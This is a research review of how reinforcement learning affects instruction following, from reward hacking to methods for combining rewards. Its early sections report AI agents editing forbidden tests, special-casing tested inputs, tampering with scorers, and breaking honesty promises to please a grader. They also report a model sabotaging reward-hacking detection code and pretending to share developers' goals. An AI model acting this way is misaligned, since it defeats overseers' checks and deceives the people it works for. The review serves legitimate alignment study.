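*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by disobeying. It adapts tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test, so that it might require 5 where the written specification requires 4. The "conflicting" version adds a contradictory test, so the program would have to return both 4 and 5. The benchmark excludes altered SWE-bench tasks that the original correct solution could still pass.

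In the main experiment, the researchers banned changes to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they found a test that contradicted the specification. An agent that followed these instructions should therefore score 0%. GPT-5 scored 76% on the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% on the conflicting ones, where Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50% and o3 scored 49%. GPT-5 broke the rules much less often on the short programming problems, passing only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

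On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly disobeyed by editing the tests, which they had been told not to do. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including writing code that treated the tested input as a special case. Such code leaves the tests unchanged but still breaks the instruction to follow the specification.

Stricter wording greatly reduced cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. With the strictest prompt, which told them to stop if they found a flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%, while o3's only fell to 33%. All four prompts banned changes to the tests, but the loosest also told the agent to pass them all, so the agent couldn't do everything the user asked.

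The gain was smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55% to 50%, a difference that could be due to chance with 349 tasks.

Giving agents an acceptable way to stop helped more. In the main experiment, agents kept receiving feedback about failed tests and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by flagging it for human attention, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Perhaps models that have learned to complete tasks obey more readily when reporting a problem counts as completing the task.

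Newer models still have this problem. Roth and colleagues also ran ImpossibleBench on all their models except Gemini, and each of the four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks, even though the same models almost always obeyed the ban on the admin folder. Roth and colleagues don't report the wording of their prompt, so we can't tell whether the newer models cheat more than GPT-5.

METR reported in 2025 that frontier models such as o3 tampered with the software that scored them. It also tried instructing models not to do this. According to Prasad and colleagues, METR found that prompts could reduce the hacking only in narrow settings, and that it was unclear whether this would carry over to other models.

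### Models before and after reinforcement learning

None of these rates shows that training is the cause. A more capable model might cheat more only because it is better at finding ways to do it. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. But *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no clear relationship between cheating and capability in its cybersecurity tests, although every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI suspects that the details of training matter more.

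Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning is a more direct test. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, did this with four pairs of models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. They used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, an agent had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The agent could report the problem or invent an answer that would pass a loose automatic check.

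The later model hacked more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the idea that RL strengthens hacking most in the kind of task it trains on. Greater skill may explain some of the increase, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to hack it. The training also differed between pairs and sometimes included rewards for other things.

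*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports an even larger gap between two models built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. But the two differ in more than RL, because R1-Zero never had the ordinary assistant training that V3 received. The benchmark's prompts also didn't forbid the shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate was 0%, so a model can go through modern post-training without learning to take shortcuts, at least on these tasks.

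*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closest to testing restrictions. It used checkpoints (saved versions) from a single RL run of o3 without safety training. It examined whether the model was trying to satisfy its developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two motives produce the same behavior when the grader rewards what the developers want.

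To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

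| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 samples, so chance can't explain the growth in the gap. The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it had become more sensitive to the grader, not simply more dishonest. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data about a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint gave an even number.

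These checkpoints aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and later safety training might have changed the result. A promise also differs somewhat from a user's ban. None of these comparisons measures how often the same model breaks an explicit ban before and after RL for task success, with the rest of training held constant.

### Giving permission during training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when RL teaches it to hack. They taught a pretrained model about some possible hacks, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to hacking.

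Around the time the model learned to reward hack, it also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

They then repeated the training with a small change to the system prompt, telling the model that hacking was acceptable. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

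The model still hacked and still earned reward for it, so hacking alone can't explain the wider misbehavior. The difference was whether the instructions allowed the hacking. In the earlier coding example, the user asks the agent to leave the tests alone, and the agent is rewarded for editing them. One lesson the model could learn is to ignore what people want whenever doing so earns reward. If the user had said that editing the tests was fine, the same edit would earn the same reward, but the model would have no reason to learn that lesson.

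This explanation fits the results, but it is still an inference about what the model learned. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured sabotage and deception rather than everyday obedience to restrictions, so their experiment doesn't show that permission during training would make an agent better at leaving tests alone. Højmark and colleagues found some related evidence when they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking. Its behavior shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

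Højmark and colleagues note that permission only partly solves the problem and can still lead to unwanted behavior elsewhere. In a separate study of the technique, Anthropic researchers found that it sometimes worked less well after more passes through the training data, and that the best wording was hard to predict.

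## What does a model lose when it is rewarded for following instructions?

A model rewarded for following instructions mostly loses answer quality. When a program rewards it only for meeting constraints, the model learns to write thinner answers, and sometimes nearly empty ones. Earlier kinds of instruction training made models worse at some standard language tasks and less faithful to their source texts. Changing the data or reward can recover much of the loss. In instruction RLVR, though, the most thoroughly tested fix also removes more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

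### The alignment tax

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 with SFT and then RLHF to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more often. But RLHF on its own pushed scores below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks: the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, a test of plausible continuations called HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an alignment tax and worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable models that were less aligned with what users want.

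To reduce the tax, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the RL stage. The model then maximised:

Objective = E[r(x, y) − β × log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × E[log π_RL(pretraining text)]

The first part is the reward model's score r minus a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps the new model π_RL close to the SFT model. The second part, with weight γ, rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. Setting γ to zero gives plain RLHF.

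The mixture reduced the performance losses on every benchmark, and the model even scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Raters liked its responses about as much as they did without the mixture.

Increasing the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the prompts used in RL, which came from OpenAI's customers and are much less varied than pretraining text. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what those customers wanted, so the penalty probably did little to protect the skills that the benchmarks test.

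This experiment rewarded the model for general human approval, so the drop in performance wasn't specifically due to rewarding instruction following. Later experiments used narrower training data and rewards, which makes it easier to see what caused a drop.

### Staying faithful to a source text

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found that instruction training can make a model worse at two common tasks, summarising a document and answering questions from it. They first trained LLaMA-7B on these tasks, then on general instruction data from which they had removed the examples that came with a source text.

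GPT-4's average rating of the model's responses to open-ended requests rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Meanwhile, the faithfulness of its summaries and full-sentence answers to the source fell from 0.82 to 0.55, as scored by a model that checks whether the source supports each sentence. Faithfulness declined much less for short answers that the model had to copy from the source.

Instruction training made the responses longer, and longer responses have more room for unsupported claims. But faithfulness also fell substantially among responses no longer than the reference answer, so length doesn't fully explain the drop.

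Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on tasks with source texts. Its score on open-ended requests fell by 38%. In a smaller sample, the score fell by 37% overall but by 22% among responses whose length had hardly changed, so some of the loss came from the model giving shorter answers after training.

The model had become better at one kind of instruction following and worse at another. The prompts for the source-based tasks told it not to include information from outside the passages, so adding such information disobeyed an explicit restriction. The paper describes this as a trade-off between instruction following and faithfulness, which is therefore not quite right.

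The two goals don't seem to conflict much either. Vicuna trained on both kinds of data at once scored 0.75 on open-ended requests and 0.80 on faithfulness, close to the best scores from either kind of training alone (0.79 and 0.82). An extra round of training on the model's own best responses raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.92. The faithfulness score may overstate the improvement, because the same automatic measure helped to pick the training examples.

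InstructGPT's results support the view that the data matters. On tasks that should be answered using only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its training prompts included summaries and questions about supplied texts, the kind of example that Wu and colleagues had removed.

Later work mostly supports this. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that examples that depend on a supplied text were rare in all three instruction datasets it examined. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes Goyal and colleagues' explanation that examples that don't depend on the text eventually dominate the training updates.

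Suppose a passage names a company's new chief executive, but the model has memorized the old one's name. If the model could answer nearly every training question from memory, training did little to teach it to rely on the passage instead. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* reports that a model stayed close to its sources after training on instructions that required strict use of the given claims. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) goes further by training on passages that contradict what the model has memorized.

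Instruction training doesn't have this effect on every model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested whether models agree with a belief in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. Pretrained models usually did so at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, and its tuned version agreed 18.1% more. A lower rate may not be a loss, since a user who states something false may want the model to object.

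### Shorter answers under simple constraints

Instruction-tuned models also tend to give worse answers when the user adds even a trivial constraint. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 40 questions, with and without a rule such as avoiding commas or the word "the". GPT-4o compared the answers side by side and rated the constrained ones 17% less comprehensive for Mistral-7B and 48% less for Qwen2.5-7B, with the other models in between.

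Ten human raters found similar drops in the three models they checked. In a smaller analysis of the same three models, only about half of the factual claims in the unconstrained answers also appeared in the constrained ones. Even a request to skip opening phrases like "Certainly!" made Qwen2.5-7B's answers 40% less comprehensive.

The models could write longer answers under the same rule. Llama-3.1-8B's answers shrank to 49% of their normal length when it was given the rule at the start, but only to 96% when it first answered without the rule and then rewrote the answer to fit it.

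Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues blame instruction tuning, because the pretrained versions of three models changed much less, by between −11% and +7%. They suggest that tuned models learn a few templates for good answers and give a minimal reply when a rule blocks the template. This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the pretrained models gave worse answers to begin with, which left less room for decline. The pretrained models may also have ignored some of the rules, and a ban on commas doesn't affect the answers of a model that keeps using them.

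Frontier models show the same weakness. Yoon and colleagues had three judge models rate answers to IFBench requests, first with the constraints included and then with them removed. Every model they compared gave worse answers with the constraints, and the drop was largest for the models that met the most constraints. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with five bare numbers and scored 2.00 out of 10, while its answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33.

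### Rewarding constraint satisfaction alone

Instruction RLVR can make this much worse, because the reward does not depend on whether the response answers the request. Pyatkin and colleagues applied it to the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, using ordinary instructions with added constraints. They also tried a mixed reward that included a reward model's score. The table includes AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses to everyday requests.

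| Test | Before | Instruction RLVR | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The AlpacaEval result is the most worrying because it suggests that the damage spread to requests without the kind of constraints used in training. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell slightly, from 68.7 to 66.4, while its maths score barely changed. GPT-4.1 also rated the model from before the training higher when it judged the IFEval and IFBench responses as answers to the requests without their constraints.

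One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model's response repeated the keywords in bold over and over instead of working out the price.

If a response earns any reward from the constraint checker, the mixed reward adds 1 when the reward model scores the response above 7 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. Training with the mixed reward preserved most of the AlpacaEval score but reduced the IFBench gain from 19 points to under 5.

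In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the shortcuts directly with "trip wires", prompts designed to elicit cheating. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like "<<title>>". A model can copy the placeholder instead of writing a title and still pass a check that only looks for the brackets. The researchers kept these prompts out of training so that the model couldn't learn to stop cheating on them while still cheating on others.

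Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when trained with program checks alone, took a known shortcut on as many as 66% of these prompts at the peak during training. A KL penalty didn't prevent this. Adding a judge model that had to confirm that the response did what the user wanted helped, lowering the rate from 14.53% to 7.60% in the paper's summary figures.

A version trained without the judge reached 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of the four models trained with it. So a higher IFEval score can be a sign of more cheating. The judge also had to be fairly capable. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on 12 general benchmarks stayed at about 67 with a 32-billion-parameter judge, but fell to 64.7 when the judge was the model's original version.

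The most thorough evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with thinking on and off, and Tülu 3 8B. They used about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. Averaged over the five settings, instruction RLVR raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

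In one example, a user asked what a Python function does and required that no word appear more than five times. Before training, the model explained the function in three sentences, met the constraint and scored 7 for quality. After training, it answered only "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

This kind of damage was common. On prompts where the models met the constraints both before and after training, quality still fell by 1.26 points on average, so the loss can't be due only to meeting harder constraints. On prompts where the models had learned to meet the constraints, quality fell by 2.05 points. Constraints on word choice produced the largest gains in constraint satisfaction, the largest drops in quality, and much shorter responses.

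Instruction RLVR often made the models worse at following instructions in the full sense. The trained models beat the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons on the rubric-based tests AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. On AdvancedIF, Qwen3-1.7B's overall pass rate fell from 18.1% to 12.4%, but Qwen3-4B's rose from 41.1% to 44.6% with thinking on.

The pattern also appears in released models. Ai2's OLMo 3 family includes three pairs of checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In all three, the RLVR checkpoint met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers than the DPO checkpoint before it. This shows that the problem isn't limited to one research team's training runs. However, the RLVR stage also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

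Rewarding a model for following instructions doesn't always make its answers worse. In *SciIF* (2026), RL with automatic checks raised the share of scientific constraints a model met from 5.0% to 11.7%, while the share of correct answers went from 24.3% to 25.7%. On IFEval, the trained model wrote fewer preambles and comments about its own answer. Readers lose nothing when these are left out, so some of the gain in constraint satisfaction doesn't make answers less useful.

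### What the checker leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the loss of quality with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. A good response should be probable given both the request and the constraints:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximises:

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

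Here p(c | y, x) is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the checker measures. The checker does not measure p(y | x), the probability of the response given the request alone. Both "config" and the three-sentence explanation met the constraint, so the checker gives them the same reward. The two differ only in p(y | x), because "config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who asks what a function does.

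To measure the missing term, the researchers showed the original model the request without its constraints and calculated how probable it found each token of the response:

ℓ(y) = (1 / |y|) × Σ log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over every token t

In this formula, |y| is the number of tokens, π_ref is the original model, and y_<t is the part of the response before token t. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average ℓ fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during instruction RLVR. It also fell in the OLMo 3 pairs, as the explanation predicts.

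The derivation is limited because it concerns probability under the original model, which is only a stand-in for what a user finds helpful. Ordinary instruction RLVR also has a term somewhat like p(y | x), since its KL penalty favors responses that the original model would have given. But that penalty depends on the request and constraints together, and its weight in these runs was only 0.001.

### Rewarding a range of likelihoods

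To include likelihood in the reward, Yoon and colleagues added a bonus that grew with ℓ when they trained Qwen3-1.7B. The average ℓ rose to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91, lower than the 2.16 from ordinary instruction RLVR. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 71% to 18%.

The model had learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so every repetition raises the average likelihood.

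Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, ℓ₀ with the constraints and ℓ₁ without, mark the ends of the range. Both are calculated given the request alone. The reward for a new response depends on where its ℓ falls:

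| Likelihood of the response | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | Share of constraints met | It may answer the request less well than the original model did |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if that share is above zero | It probably still answers the request |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | It is suspiciously predictable and may be repetitive |

Sometimes ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, which leaves no range for a bonus. The response then gets the ordinary reward up to ℓ₁ and no reward above it.

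GRPO can magnify a bonus as small as 0.1 because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If the model samples four responses that all meet every constraint, and two of them fall within the range, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The two within the range get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Under ordinary instruction RLVR, all four would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

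When the researchers removed the lower limit of the range, so that very unlikely responses could also earn the bonus, Qwen3-1.7B's quality fell to 2.16 and its responses shrank to 106 tokens on average. When they removed the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and responses grew to 780 tokens.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, about 43% of the gain from ordinary instruction RLVR, while quality rose slightly from 4.51 to 4.59. Some of the extra gain from ordinary RLVR mattered little because it came from responses that barely answered the request. On the rubric-based tests, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons.

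Strengthening the KL penalty was a much worse way to protect quality because, in the earlier comparison with Qwen3-1.7B, it removed nearly all of the gain in constraint satisfaction. The penalty discourages any departure from the original model's responses to the constrained prompts, and the original model failed about 78% of those prompts. It therefore suppresses changes that would meet the constraints as well as changes that strip the answer of content. CALIF lets the model change freely as long as its answer stays within the range, and it still worked without any KL penalty.

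The quality scores in these training experiments come from a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rated each response by itself. This method can miss large losses in quality. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had a judge rate Llama-3.1-8B's answers one at a time, it found that the added rules reduced quality by 3.5%. When the same judge compared the answers side by side, it found a 23% loss in comprehensiveness.

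So the scores may understate the damage from ordinary instruction RLVR and miss a drawback of CALIF. Yoon and colleagues compared the two methods side by side, and CALIF won 78% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. A comparison with the original model, preferably by human raters, would be more useful.

The trained models were also small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at meeting a constraint without dropping content, or it might be better at exploiting the checker. CALIF assumes that the original model answers the bare request well. If it doesn't, the upper limit could penalise better answers.

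Developers can instead include a judge model in the reward. For Tülu 3 8B, a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge led to slightly higher quality than CALIF (5.43 compared with 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89% compared with 29.78%). The judge also had to score responses throughout training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with both program checks and judges, and reports a 24.7% gain on IFBench during RL. IFBench scores can't show whether answer quality declined.

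## Does the reward leave the instruction out?

The reward often leaves the instruction out. Maths RLVR rewards only the right final answer, so nothing in it favors keeping to a word limit. This explains why maths training may fail to protect instruction following. In most experiments that reward both correct answers and instruction following, both improve. But the missing reward doesn't explain why instruction following should get worse when following instructions wouldn't lower the model's reward.

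### When disobedience pays

Suppose a model is given a maths problem with a word limit. If it keeps to the limit, it has to skip some working and gets the right answer 60% of the time. If it ignores the limit, it gets the right answer 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.6 for keeping to the limit and 0.7 for ignoring it. Training therefore favors ignoring the limit, even if the user has no use for a long response.

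Now add a bonus, w, for keeping to the limit:

Average reward for obeying = 0.6 + w

Average reward for disobeying = 0.7

Obeying the instruction earns more reward once w is above 0.1. But the model also gets the bonus w for short wrong answers, and if w is 1, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long right one. A developer can avoid this by giving the bonus only when the answer is right. Obeying then earns 0.6 × (1 + w), which is more than 0.7 once w is above about 0.17.

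If the model were right 70% of the time whether or not it obeyed the instruction, the answer-only reward would favor neither, and any bonus for obeying, however small, would be enough to favor it. So it matters whether obeying makes the model less accurate. On MathIF it often did, since most models got worse at maths when the prompt included constraints.

### What the theory proves

*The Policy Cliff* puts the argument in mathematical form. It treats writing a response as a series of choices, in which the state is the text so far and each action is the next token. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The theory also needs some technical conditions, which any model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length meets. Its main simplification is to study the optimal policy, the behavior that earns the most reward possible, rather than the behavior a real training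 run reaches.

The paper splits the reward that the developer really wants into two parts:

R_true = R_train + R_missing

For example, R_train might score the answer and R_missing the constraint. Suppose a model is optimal for R_train but sometimes reaches a point where one of the best next tokens under R_train would get a higher R_missing reward than the model's usual choice. The paper proves that this model is not optimal for R_true, because choosing that token more often would increase its R_missing reward without reducing its R_train reward.

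The theorem applies only when obeying the instruction doesn't lower the reward. If obeying lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%, it isn't one of the best choices under R_train, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The paper also shows that if two tokens are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only best choice. The optimal behavior can therefore change abruptly, which is the "cliff" of the title. The highest achievable reward still changes smoothly, by at most ε / (1 − γ) when no single reward changes by more than ε. A bonus for randomness in the model's choices removes the cliff, but the model then picks the best token less reliably.

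These proofs show that an answer-only reward permits disobedience, not that it causes it. A model that always obeys could also be optimal under R_train. The paper calls disobedience "the path of least resistance", but the theorem doesn't measure resistance or effort. The paper also says that the models in the MathIF experiment lost the unrewarded skill because their capacity went to the rewarded goal. This is an interpretation of Fu and colleagues' results, most of which could be due to chance, and the theory has no term for capacity.

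The paper's own experiment trained a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests. A slight change to the safety reward model shifted scores on many safety and values tests, and so did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. This suggests that training with several rewards is sensitive to small changes. But the experiment compared single training runs, which can differ by chance, and it didn't test whether the model followed constraints.

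### How GRPO merges two rewards

The obvious remedy is to reward both the answer and the constraint. Developers usually add the rewards together and let GRPO normalise the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company Nvidia, show that this discards information. Suppose GRPO samples two responses, and each can earn 1 point for the right answer and 1 point for meeting the constraint:

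| Total for response A | Total for response B | GRPO advantages (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1, +1 |
| 0 | 2 | −1, +1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1, +1 |

Response B gets the same advantage whether it met one goal or both. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 0.71 instead of 1 in every row.)

The example makes the problem look worse than it is. GRPO still favors the better response in every row, and when totals of 0, 1 and 2 occur in the same group, they get different advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. But GRPO loses the relative strength of the signal from one prompt to another.

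A more serious problem for instruction following is that GRPO can give the constraint less weight than the developer intended. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, show that normalising the total weights each reward by its standard deviation within the group. The four responses to the pencil question illustrate this. The maths reward had twice the standard deviation of the constraint reward, so maths counts twice as much:

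| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dollars, both constraints met | 2 | +1.34 | +2 |
| 8 dollars, stray comma | 1.5 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 6 dollars, both constraints met | 1 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 6 dollars, stray comma | 0.5 | −1.34 | −2 |

Although the reward now includes the constraints, GRPO still makes the correct response with a stray comma more likely.

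Normalisation can make a small bonus count as much as a large one, as with CALIF's bonus of 0.1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a case of this in agents trained with GRPO. Changing the weight of an extra reward over a tenfold range had no clear effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every weight. The threshold of 0.1 in the earlier example is correct for average reward but a poor guide to choosing a bonus for GRPO.

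### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, calculates an advantage for each reward before adding them:

A_i = Σ (r_k,i − mean r_k) / std r_k, summed over every reward k

Here r_k,i is reward k for response i. This gives the last column of the pencil table, where training neither encourages nor discourages a response that meets only one goal. In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 2 now produce advantages of −2 and +2, twice as large as for totals of 0 and 1. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow as developers add more rewards.

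GDPO still can't separate every case. Suppose several responses each meet exactly one of two goals, and the goals have equal weights. Whenever one reward is 1 the other is 0, so the two normalised rewards cancel out, and the model learns nothing from the group, just as with GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe three such responses and write that GDPO would give them nonzero advantages, which isn't true with equal weights.

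Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool use, with one reward for calling the right tool and another for following a required output format. Averaged over five runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less, 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would separate totals of 1 and 2, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model then never learned the format.

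In another experiment, they rewarded right answers to maths problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B:

| Training | Right answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for right answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for right answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

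AIME has few problems, so differences of a few points are uncertain, but GDPO also beat GRPO on AIME with the two other models tested. With both methods, accuracy fell when the model received the length reward whether or not its answer was right. Brevity is easier to learn than maths. When a smaller model was trained, its length reward reached the maximum within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped. Halving the weight of the length reward made little difference. Giving the length reward only for right answers worked much better, and with GDPO the model became more accurate and more concise than it was before training.

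This experiment is only indirectly about instruction following, because the limit came from the developers' reward and not from a user's request. Bai and colleagues tested instruction following directly with a small model from the LongCat family, made by the Chinese company Meituan. They trained it on maths, coding, writing and instruction following in one run, with different rewards for each:

| Training | IFEval | AIME 2024 | Creative writing |
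|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.64 | 59.58 | 30.10 |
| GRPO | 76.52 | 60.21 | 26.10 |
| GDPO | 78.56 | 58.54 | 24.00 |
| RDPO | 83.55 | 60.42 | 21.50 |

GDPO's lead over GRPO on IFEval could be due to chance. RDPO, the researchers' own method, addresses two weaknesses they see in GDPO. First, a single unusual response can dominate an update. For example, if one response in eight meets a constraint, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. RDPO compresses such extreme advantages. Second, GDPO double-counts rewards that measure nearly the same thing, so RDPO removes the correlation between rewards.

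RDPO improved the model's instruction following the most and preserved its maths score, but it also lowered its creative writing score the most, even though writing was one of the rewarded tasks. In the full-size LongCat-Flash, RDPO raised IFEval from 86.1 to 90.4 and creative writing from 70.6 to 89.0, so the writing loss may be specific to the small model.

### Combining the updates instead of the rewards

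*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards separate for longer. It calculates a gradient for each reward, the direction in which to change the model's weights to increase that reward. It then combines the gradients.

If two gradients are compatible but one is much larger, a plain sum mostly follows the larger one. ORPG moves the sum towards a more balanced version, in which a size ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. If the gradients conflict and one goal has priority, ORPG removes the part of the secondary gradient that opposes it:

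New g_s = g_s − (g_p · g_s / ‖g_p‖²) × g_p

Here g_p is the gradient for the priority goal and g_s the gradient for the secondary one. If g_p is (2, 0) and g_s is (−1, 1), their plain sum is (1, 1), which halves the movement towards the priority goal. ORPG changes g_s to (0, 1), so the sum is (2, 1) and the movement towards the priority goal is fully preserved. This guarantee holds only for the immediate direction of the update, before other steps in the optimiser change it.

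Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. Across five tests, ORPG raised average accuracy by 1.1 points to 66.7% and shortened responses by 19%. GRPO and GDPO shortened responses by half or more but lowered average accuracy by about 5 and 6 points, respectively. Some of ORPG's advantage may come from comparing lengths only among correct responses.

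They also trained the model for helpfulness and harmlessness, giving the two goals equal priority. ORPG scored higher than GRPO and GDPO on both. Removing the step that balances compatible gradients lowered the average helpfulness score from 5.59 to 5.21, while removing the step that resolves conflicts lowered it only to 5.56. The two gradients were compatible for most of the training, so the main difficulty in this experiment was that one signal outweighed the other, not that the goals conflicted. However, the test scores came from reward models, and neither experiment included explicit constraints from users.

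### Rewarding the answer and the constraint together

If instruction following weakens because training doesn't reward it, adding that reward should reduce the decline. The most direct test is in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-0.6B on maths problems with added constraints and tested it on the 420 prompts of MathIF. One version of GRPO rewarded only responses that passed every check, and another rewarded responses based on the share of checks they passed.

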